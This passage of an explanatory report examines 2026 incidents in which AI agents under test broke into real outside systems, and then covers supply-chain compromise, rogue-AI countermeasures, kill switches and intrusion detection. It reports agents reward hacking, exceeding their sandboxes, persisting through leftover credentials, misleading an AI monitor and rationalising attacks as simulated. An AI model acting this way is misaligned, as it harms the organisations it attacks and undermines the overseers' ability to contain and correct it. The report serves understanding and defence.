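| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version), January | Outside organisations' systems | Yes | Anthropic, about seven months later | Unclear beyond the break-in |
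| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and user database | Yes | Anthropic, on 24 July | Agents downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious package; a security company's database | Yes | The package registry, within about an hour; Anthropic, on 24 July | Theft and use of the security company's credentials |
| Anthropic research model | One company's online application | Yes | Anthropic, on 24 July | Unclear beyond the break-in |
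| Models tested by AISI, July | An open-source project's maintainer and other people online | Unclear | AISI, within three days | None found |
| Meta model | One company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google model | Three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July happened in April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. This is worrying because the agents had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Once Anthropic looked, it found the incidents in two days because it had kept records of everything the agents did. A victim without such records would have a much harder time finding a break-in.

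Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that commentators were lumping together cases with different failures. He thought the cases shared a lack of monitoring, and said "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI is a partial exception, because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its network on 28 July, and staff had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But AISI accepts that it had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

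#### Did the agents know the targets were real?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and admitted that it should have relied less on Claude's stated beliefs.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The research model first decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, because when Anthropic reran it from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

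The most troubling case is Mythos 5, which wrote early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet it was using was not real. It needed an account to publish the package, and at one point it tried to find money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic later edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, and reran the model. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more readily but was about as likely to attack. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. Its reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic later tested on the transcript.

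AISI ran a similar check on its own incident and reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Mistaken belief therefore does not explain Mythos 5's attacks, though it does explain some of the other 2026 incidents, particularly the one involving Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation.

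Newer models seem to behave better, but the problem remains. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

#### Incidents nobody has disclosed

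There may well be more cases. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that new laws in California and New York require AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in did not meet that threshold, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. In May, METR had already published a list of 44 incidents at leading AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents had broken out of test environments, and others had faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

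### A warning of takeover, or a failure of containment?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, has judged the Hugging Face incident to be more than halfway to an AI takeover. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told Booth the incident was a "wake-up call" about losing control of powerful AI. He asked what people should expect of much stronger models if nobody could contain one this capable.

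Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, blames ordinary bad engineering. "Sandboxes are actually notoriously insecure," she told Booth, referring to the software enclosures where companies test agents. OpenAI's sandbox let agents connect to a service that fetched software packages, so in Khlaaf's view it was never truly sealed. She has audited systems like those in nuclear power plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet.

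Khlaaf is right about the immediate cause. A physically separate network would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and a correctly configured test would have prevented the Anthropic incidents. But better engineering has limits, because many useful agents need internet access, and AISI deliberately enabled it to make its tests realistic. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that companies should improve containment but also prepare for a world in which even best practice is not good enough.

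#### Motive

These agents were trying to pass tests, and no published evidence suggests that any of them sought power for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI traces the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In one of the research model's training runs, agents sometimes earned rewards after probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and this probing became more common as training went on.

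This supports Khlaaf's reading only up to a point. The usual argument for taking takeover seriously requires only an agent that seeks access and resources because they help with almost any goal, even if it has no desire to rule the world. The agents at OpenAI collected passwords, administrator rights and outside computing for the sake of a benchmark score. Some also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to help the group, so it is too simple to say that each agent was only after its own score. But the recruiting agents often picked ones that were short of time or believed they could no longer pass, so the recruits seem to have given up less.

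OpenAI had also removed its usual restraints. The company reports that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it gave them the instructions and software that its ordinary products use. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has the most to gain from the result. If the result holds up, the incident is a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use but a better guide to how they behave inside AI companies, where models often run without those restraints.

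#### Persistence

The agents lasted longer at OpenAI than they should have, using the message board for more than two months. OpenAI evicted them on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Other agents regained administrator access on 19 July after finding notes, passwords and code that earlier ones had left behind. No individual agent had to keep running for this to happen. Killing every running agent is therefore not enough if that material stays in place.

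However, all of this depended on OpenAI continuing to launch new agents. The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and nothing in the accounts from OpenAI or METR suggests that an agent copied its own weights elsewhere, as smaller models have done in laboratory tests. When Hugging Face cancelled the credentials, some of the remaining agents noted that access had failed and waited for it to return. When OpenAI stopped the tests, the agents stopped. The incident therefore fell short of AI control, although both companies were slow to intervene.

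The Anthropic cases show even less persistence. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to.

#### Scale

Unauthorised AI intrusion is the third of the five claims, so "more than halfway" is fair as a count of steps, but the steps are not equally large. The 2026 incidents had perhaps a few dozen known victims in total, including organisations and individuals, while ordinary botnets contain millions of devices.

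About 700 agents worked together on one target without anyone directing them, which was a new scale of coordination. OpenAI considers this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. However, the agents ran on computing that OpenAI paid for.

Counting victims could also understate the danger, because many other organisations rely on Hugging Face, and the agents got as far as proposing a change to its private source code. A single Mythos 5 agent went further. Its package was available for about an hour on the registry from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems it had not chosen as targets installed it in that time.

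## Could one intruder reach every kind of system and stay there?

One intruder could plausibly get into some systems of every kind, because very different organisations depend on the same few suppliers. A major intelligence service may already have done so. Global compromise would be far harder, and no publicly known attack has taken control of most systems in even one layer. Staying would be harder still, because the intruder would have to survive every repair, replacement and search.

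### The case that it could

Most personal computers run Windows, and nearly every smartphone runs Android or Apple's iOS. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than half of the world's cloud computing. A handful of organisations issue most of the certificates websites use, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips. Programmers everywhere build their products from the same open-source packages.

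Three incidents give some idea of how far trouble at one supplier can spread. For each, it is important to distinguish between the machines exposed to the problem, those it affected, and those an intruder controlled.

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the US government's audit office, GAO, describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service got into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. The Russians later hid a backdoor (a secret way in) inside genuine Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June 2020. A security firm found the first evidence in November. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update, and that the Russians went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. The White House counted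 slightly more, nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. By either count, the Russians compromised roughly 0.6% of the customers who could have received a tampered update.

That percentage is low mainly because the spies wanted intelligence and picked the customers most worth spying on, not because a barrier kept them from the rest. GAO points out that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations.

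Spies also have limited time, and AI agents could let them attack more networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardest simulated company network cost $168 in computing. At that price, attacking 18,000 networks would cost about $3 million, which a government or a large criminal gang could afford. Attacking real networks would presumably cost more because they have defenders, but a future intruder with a backdoor into 18,000 organisations might well use it in every one.

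Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of software packages. The faulty feature dated from 2013, and an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021. News of it leaked on 9 December, a day before the official fix. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, estimated in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that hundreds of millions of devices were potentially affected. Five days after the leak, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw.

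Nobody knows how many of those attempts worked. The board found that attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. But it found that no authoritative source tracks exploitation and that many organisations do not collect the information. Defenders had no list of the products that contained Log4j, and one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or more.

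The faulty update that grounded flights in July 2024 came from CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs on the computers of many large organisations. It crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Nobody gained control of the devices, but the outage is a fair measure of how many machines one supplier can change before anyone stops it.

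| Incident | Exposed | Affected | Controlled by an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nearly 18,000 customers | Unclear how many of these installed the backdoor | About 100 organisations |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Hundreds of millions of devices | No reliable count | No reliable count |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Windows machines with its recent software, online during the 78 minutes | 8.5 million | None |

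The SolarWinds row counts organisations, each of which may own thousands of machines, so the rows are not directly comparable. But in both incidents with usable numbers, the supplier reached a small minority of the world's computers.

An intruder could reach much more by compromising the companies that make operating systems. Someone who secretly controlled the update systems of Microsoft, Apple and Google could in principle reach most of the world's personal computers and phones, and from there the accounts of the people who run everything else. This is the most plausible route to global compromise. It would require break-ins at three companies with some of the best security teams in the world, and the intruder would have to avoid mistakes. If a malicious update crashed machines, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did, people would notice within the hour.

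### Would AI have to break cryptography?

A software maker signs an update with a secret key, and computers check the signature with a matching public key. Someone who could work out the secret key from the public one could forge updates or pose as a bank's website. In 2026, AI produced two results that seemed to bring this closer.

HAWK is a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. Experts had already reviewed the scheme for two years. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack,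 but HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. The team behind HAWK withdrew it (Wetmore, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026).

No product needs to change, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack does not work on the other candidates. Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. Even that attack would require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice.

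The other result concerns RSA, an older and very widely used system. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a much larger number. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that Stephen Weis of Anthropic, using Claude, had factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition had set the previous record, 862 bits, 16 days earlier. In both cases AI agents adapted existing software to run on faster chips, so the records came from engineering and did not reveal a new weakness in RSA.

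RSA keys in modern systems are much longer. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits and that of a 2048-bit key, today's recommended minimum, at 107. Each bit of strength doubles the work, so factoring the 2048-bit key would take about 8.6 billion (2^33) times as much. The new record, an 896-bit key, adds only one or two bits of strength, so it hardly changes the comparison.

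Old systems with 1024-bit keys are in more danger. By the usual formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, but Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of data-centre chips. Each factorisation breaks only one key, but if a manufacturer used that key to sign updates for a whole line of routers or industrial controllers, breaking it might be enough to compromise the whole line.

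Another method, which forges RSA signatures without factoring, attracted attention the same month. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that the research dates from 2007, that a 1024-bit demonstration took more than five months, and that the method fails against signatures with the usual formatting.

Ordinary mistakes are a more immediate problem than new mathematics. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes hundreds of keys in real use that anyone with the right method can factor quickly, because faulty software had filled the secret numbers with too many zeros. At SolarWinds, the Russians tampered with the software before the company released it, so customers received the backdoor from a supplier they trusted, and the Russians didn't need to break any cryptography. An AI intruder would probably find it easier to copy that approach or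 steal a key than to break one.

### The barriers

#### Differences between systems

CrowdStrike's faulty update did not affect Macs or Linux machines, according to the company's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*. Such differences between systems have limited nearly every outbreak on record, because attackers had to prepare a separate attack for each type of system and seldom did.

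The variety of computer systems is the barrier that more capable AI weakens most. Mythos Preview found flaws in all the major operating systems, and the Toronto worm took over very different machines on one network. Variety still slows intruders, because they need a working attack for each product and some products are obscure. But attacking many products no longer requires a large team of specialists.

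#### Segmentation

When a network is divided, an intruder who gets into the reception desk's computer still has to break into the payroll system. AI seems to weaken this protection too, judging by the Zero Energy test, but nobody was defending that network. On a defended network, each boundary slows an intruder down and creates another chance for someone to notice.

#### Offline machines and backups

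CrowdStrike's update also missed every machine that did not connect during those 78 minutes. Being offline is the barrier that depends least on the intruder's skill. To reach a computer with no connection, an AI would have to get a person to carry something in, by trickery, payment or a tampered product. Even then, the AI could not send new instructions, so any agent on the machine would have to run on that machine's hardware without outside help.

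Restoring from a backup may not remove an intruder, because even an offline copy is clean only if it predates the intrusion. Orion customers who restored their systems in December 2020 from a copy made that summer might have restored the backdoor as well.

#### Industrial equipment

Controllers in a power station or a chemical plant use unusual hardware and software, and an attacker who wants to do more than halt operations has to understand the physical process. AI reduces the need for expertise, because a model can read the manuals. It helps an attacker much less against valves and switches that people can operate manually. After intruders cut power to part of Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

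#### Active defenders

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders have an advantage because they can "shape the battlefield" by arranging their own systems to suit themselves. According to BBC Science Focus, the centre also considers AI attackers clumsy for now and likely to set off alerts. Models have improved a great deal since the centre wrote that in spring 2026. Defenders use AI too, and no published study has tested the newest models against a competent security team, so it is hard to say which side is gaining.

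#### Computing power, electricity and maintenance

A large model needs expensive chips, electricity, and people to replace failed parts and keep the power stations running. Smaller models may soon reduce the need for data-centre chips. The need for human maintenance seems much more likely to last, because no AI system can run a power grid, a chip factory and a repair service without people.

However, this protects people only in an open conflict. An AI that stayed hidden would not have to maintain anything, because the owners would keep paying for electricity and replacing broken disks. But it would have to use little enough computing power to avoid suspicion, which would limit how large a model it could run and how much it could do.

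### Layer by layer

Nobody keeps an official list of the largest compromise in each layer, so the table gives the largest well-documented case where one is obvious and the best-known case otherwise. Except for BadBox 2.0 and SolarWinds, the figures come from governments and security companies and are widely repeated.

| Layer | Shared weakness | Main barrier | Largest or best-known compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
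| Personal and connected devices | A few operating systems; cheap devices that nobody updates | Many makers; automatic fixes | BadBox 2.0, 2025: over 10 million devices |
| Company servers | Common business software and open-source packages | Segmentation; security teams | Microsoft Exchange, 2021: tens of thousands of organisations |
| Cloud services | Three dominant providers | Separation between customers; constant monitoring | Microsoft's cloud email, 2023: 22 organisations and over 500 people |
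| Routing | A few makers of routers; trust between neighbouring networks | About 77,900 separately run networks | Salt Typhoon, 2024: at least nine US telecoms companies |
| Naming system | 12 root operators; a few name-server programs | Varied software; stored answers | Sea Turtle, 2017–2019: about 40 organisations |
| Certificates and updates | Every computer trusts the same few issuers and makers | Closely guarded keys; gradual release of updates | DigiNotar, 2011: over 500 false certificates; SolarWinds, 2020: nearly 18,000 customers exposed |
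| Firmware and chips | Few makers; owners cannot inspect them | Different code for each model | Small numbers of chosen targets; no reliable count |
| Industrial systems | Common controllers; ordinary office PCs connected to them | Differences between sites; manual operation | Ukraine's power grid, 2015: three companies, about 225,000 customers |
| Offline machines | Memory sticks, spare parts and updates that people carry in | No connection | Stuxnet, found in 2010: about 1,000 centrifuges at one Iranian plant |

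None of these cases affected more than half the systems in its layer, and most affected a tiny fraction. Many different groups carried them out. But several states have succeeded in more than one layer, as Russia did with SolarWinds and the Ukrainian grid, so one intruder can reach more than one kind of system. The numbers are small partly because spies and saboteurs choose their targets, and every extra victim increases the risk of discovery.

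### Why staying is harder than entering

An intruder needs to succeed only once to get into a computer. To stay, it has to outlast each fix, each reinstallation and the eventual replacement of the machine. Adding removal to the logistic equation for worms shows what this means for something that spreads:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

As before, I is the number of infected machines, N the number of vulnerable ones and β the initial rate of spread. The new term, γ, is the rate at which owners clean infected machines. If γ is larger than β, the infection dies out. Otherwise the number of infected machines settles at N(1 − γ/β).

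To hold half of the vulnerable machines indefinitely, the intruder must therefore spread at least twice as fast as owners remove it. If only 60% of all computers are vulnerable, then to hold a majority of all computers it must spread more than six times as fast as owners remove it. The equation assumes that a cleaned machine can be reinfected. Owners who also install the fix reduce N, so the intruder would need a steady supply of new flaws to keep the same number of machines.

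However, removal can be slow and incomplete, so staying in a few valuable targets may not be so hard. In 2021, attackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, and could leave behind tools that kept working after the owner installed the fix. GAO also warned that the Russians might still have undiscovered access to some networks a year after the SolarWinds breach was discovered.

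Central control made the Emotet botnet easy for criminals to run, but also easy for police to remove. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in less than ten months, by the US Justice Department's count. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled it, and that April they used those servers to send victims' machines a file that removed it. But Emotet was back by November, because some of the people behind it were still free to rebuild it.

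An AI could be harder to remove than Emotet if its copies, like Sality's, needed no central server. The intrusion could restart from a surviving copy, or from passwords and notes like those that agents left behind at OpenAI, just as a botnet can return while the criminals behind it are at large.

### Last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the research organisation RAND, examined three drastic options for a government trying to get rid of an AI that had already spread around the world. He chose them because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice.

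#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much damage the explosions would do, because buildings weaken the pulse. A metal-sided building without windows would cut the pulse's strength tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded targets.

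The pulse would probably do more harm to power grids, which people need at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts that this is viable, and that doubt seems justified.

#### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. One is for the largest carriers to stop announcing routes all at once, which would make most of the internet unreachable, but most of those carriers are probably based outside the United States. Another is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system. This looks easier to arrange, since nine of the twelve organizations that run them have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries. Most lookups would fail after about a day without the root servers. People would struggle without domain names, but an AI could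 use numerical addresses instead.

Physically cutting the connections would be more thorough, but it would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and about 600 undersea cables, built or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. Copies would keep running on the machines they had already reached, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet to coordinate the work. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also lose a service they depend on.

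#### Specialised AI

The remaining option is to fight AI with AI. Vermeer describes two such tools. "Digital vermin" would spread by themselves and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. The hunter might have more computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But to win, the hunter might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, though they do not exist yet.

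He concludes that existing tools may not be effective, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together beforehand. This is reasonable for the extreme case he studied, in which an AI threatens humanity, is already global or about to be, and could survive without human maintainers. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Those would probably be much more useful against any AI that exists now, and many countries could take them at the same time if they had agreed on a plan.

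*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an early rehearsal for a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran the exercise four times, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers.

### What companies can switch off

AI companies have less drastic options, which work best on the companies' own computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that even there, no single switch can shut down a powerful system, because it runs across many machines. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims for severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

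A switch of this kind works only when monitoring triggers it. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time.

Businesses that use other companies' agents can buy similar controls. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials that agents need. That should stop an agent that relies on those credentials, but not one that has stolen other credentials. Neither MuleSoft's switch nor OpenAI's would stop a copy of an open-weight model running on hijacked machines.

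Controls built into chips could reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that the authorities could cut off an AI's computing power even on stolen hardware. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need to withstand determined attempts to bypass them, and countries would have to agree to put them in every advanced chip. The millions of chips already in use would presumably keep working without a licence. The licensing system would also be one more supplier that everyone depended on, and an intruder who took it over might be able to switch off the defenders' computers.

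## How is a hidden compromise discovered?

Most discoveries begin when someone notices an intruder's activity. An intruder that copied no data, contacted nobody and used no computing power would be very hard to find, but it would also gain little. Defenders look for intruders' activity in several places, each of which has blind spots. They can also check whether software has changed, and use evidence that an intruder on the computer cannot alter, such as readings from an electricity meter.

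### Where defenders look

#### Telemetry from the machine

Telemetry is the data a computer sends to a monitoring system about its own activity. On a company laptop, a security program records which programs start, what started them, which files they change and which addresses they contact. It sends these records to a central server, where software compares them with known attack patterns and the laptop's usual behaviour. If a clerk's word processor starts collecting passwords at 3 a.m., the software raises an alert and an analyst decides whether to investigate.

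Hugging Face detected the AI agents in its systems in July 2026 by connecting several signals that its language models had separated from routine activity in the telemetry, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company then ran its own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity.

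Some systems cannot run a security program. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes spies who hide in such systems, including equipment at the edge of a company's network and the software that divides one server among many users. Telemetry can also miss an intruder who uses a stolen password and an administrator's ordinary tools, because each action looks like normal work. An intruder with administrator rights may delete the logs, so Mandiant recommends copying them to central storage immediately and raising an alert if a machine stops sending them.

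#### Network traffic

Routers and firewalls can record which machines communicated, when, and how much data they sent. Analysts establish what is normal and look for exceptions, such as a printer that contacts a foreign server every night. The records come from the network equipment, so they can reveal an intruder on a device that has no telemetry of its own.

The Russian security company Kaspersky (2023) discovered a spying campaign against dozens of its own employees by monitoring the office Wi-Fi network it kept for mobile devices. Several iPhones were behaving suspiciously, and Kaspersky found that previously unknown spyware had complete control of them. *Operation Triangulation* (Paganini, 2023) reports that the campaign had begun by 2019, about four years before Kaspersky discovered it.

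Most network traffic is encrypted, so records of it usually show that two machines communicated but not what they sent. An intruder is hard to detect if they send very little data or use a cloud service that the staff also use.

#### Decoys and unused addresses

A decoy system, or honeypot, is a computer set up to look like a real server. It has no legitimate users, so almost any contact with it deserves attention, and its owner records everything that reaches it. A decoy password works the same way if trying it sets off an alarm.

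In March 2025 the security company GreyNoise used decoys that imitated Asus home routers to discover a campaign in which attackers had gained lasting access to nearly 9,000 real ones. GreyNoise had seen only about 30 related requests in three months, which would have been easy to overlook on a machine with ordinary traffic.

Researchers also monitor blocks of internet addresses with no machines behind them, because a worm that picks targets at random will try those addresses too. If they monitor one in every 256 addresses, a copy of the Slammer worm sending 4,000 probes per second would reach the monitored block about 16 times a second. A copy of a worm that sent one probe per minute would take more than four hours on average to reach it once.

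A worm with a list of real targets would never contact the unused addresses, and a careful intruder might avoid the decoys. Decoy passwords seem more promising against AI agents that try every credential they find. Guan and colleagues observed that their worm systematically reused passwords from one machine on others, but they had not designed it to be careful.

#### Memory and disks

When investigators suspect a machine, they can search it. They copy its memory while it is still running, because some malware exists only there and disappears when the power goes off. They then copy the disk and examine both copies on a clean computer. They look for fragments of known malware, programs that start automatically for no good reason, and files with dates that do not fit the other records.

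Kaspersky could not do all of this with its employees' phones because, as its report *Operation Triangulation* (2023) explains, a modern iPhone cannot be inspected from the inside. The investigators searched backups of the phones instead and found traces of the spyware. However, a backup contains only some of a phone's files, so finding nothing would not have shown that a phone was clean.

Network equipment presents a similar problem. Kutscher points out that it has little storage and cannot run the usual tools, so a search may find too little to confirm that an attacker was there. Searches also take skilled labour, and few owners can afford to search machines they have no reason to suspect.

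#### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders can see evidence of a compromise that the victim cannot. Police may find a company's files on a criminal's server, or a security firm may recognise an intruder it has already seen elsewhere. But outsiders usually see only the results of an intrusion, so their warning may come after the intruder has taken what it wanted. In ransomware cases, the attackers often reveal the compromise themselves when they demand money.

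### How long discovery takes

In Mandiant's investigations from 2025, victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. They learned of it from an outside organisation in 34% of cases and from the attacker in 14%.

Dwell time is the time between when an intruder gets in and when someone discovers the intrusion. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got themselves hired. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network equipment, averaged 393 days. According to a summary on longform.social, the median was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 when an outsider told them.

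A long stay also makes the investigation harder. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so when they discover an intruder that has been there for a year, they may have no record of how it got in.

Like other incident records, these figures leave out intrusions that nobody found. Suppose defenders eventually find a share f of all intrusions, and count each of the others as lasting longer than any that they found. The true median is then the recorded dwell time at this percentile:

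50/f

If defenders find 80% of intrusions, the true median is at the 62.5th percentile of the recorded times, which is somewhat more than the recorded median of 14 days. If they find fewer than half, most intrusions are never discovered, so the recorded median doesn't describe the typical one. Nobody knows what fraction of intrusions defenders find. It is probably much lower for home devices, which have no security team, than for the companies that hire Mandiant.

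The same bias makes trends hard to interpret. Kutscher thinks the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. But the median would also have risen if defenders had become better at finding old, well-hidden intruders, because those cases would have entered the statistics.

### Checking whether software has changed

Integrity checks look for unwanted changes to software. They do not depend on the intruder's behaviour, so they can reveal a backdoor that nobody has used yet. But each check relies on something the intruder might also have compromised.

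#### File fingerprints

A file's fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and with modern hashing methods nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The maker publishes the correct fingerprint, and users compare it with the one they calculate from the file they received.

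According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, a user warned Codecov, which makes software-testing tools, in April 2021 that its script did not match the published fingerprint. Intruders had been altering the script since the end of January. Thousands of organisations used Codecov, so apparently very few had made this simple comparison.

A user who checks a file against its published fingerprint has to trust that fingerprint and the program that calculates the file's fingerprint. Even then, a match shows only that the file is the one the maker released. The tampered SolarWinds updates would have passed this check because SolarWinds released them itself.

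#### Rebuilding from source

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the file that a computer runs. If several people compile the same source code independently, their files should be identical to the official release. A difference could mean that someone tampered with the release while it was being built.

Rebuilding a program from its source code and comparing the result with the released version might have exposed the backdoor in SolarWinds's Orion software, because the intruders inserted it while the software was being built. But outsiders did not have Orion's source code, so they could not have rebuilt it. Anyone doing this check must also trust the source code, and must trust the compiler unless they use several different ones. The two versions can also differ for harmless reasons, such as the compiler writing the date into the file. There does not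 seem to be a well-known case in which a rebuild was the first thing to expose a real backdoor.

#### Public certificate logs

After the false DigiNotar certificates of 2011, engineers at Google developed public logs of website certificates. The main browsers now require every new certificate to be in these logs, which are designed so that entries are hard to delete unnoticed. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it did not request. In September 2015, Google used the logs to discover that a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

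The logs help only if someone reads them. In September 2025 Cloudflare learned that a Croatian issuer had been creating unauthorised certificates for one of its best-known services since 2024. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them.

Website owners have to trust log operators to show everyone the same entries, and browsers to reject certificates missing from the logs. The logs also cannot reveal an intruder who has stolen the secret key for a genuine certificate.

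#### Reports from the hardware

Many computers contain a security chip that can record which code ran when the machine started. Each piece of start-up code calculates a fingerprint of the next piece and stores it in the chip before running that piece. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints, and another computer can detect altered firmware by comparing the list with the expected one.

The owner has to trust the chip and its maker, the first piece of code to run, and whoever keeps the expected list. The report covers only start-up, so it would not reveal a break-in an hour later. Organisations mostly use these reports to keep altered machines off their networks, and public accounts of finding an intruder this way are rare.

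### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in early 2022 and over two years gained the trust of the volunteer who maintained it. Meanwhile, other people, who may not have been real, pressed the volunteer to hand over control. Jia Tan then used that position to insert a backdoor, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. The backdoor would have let an attacker run commands on a machine through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

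Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two releases containing the backdoor to late February and 9 March 2024. The backdoor had been crashing some systems, and the March release included an attempted fix.

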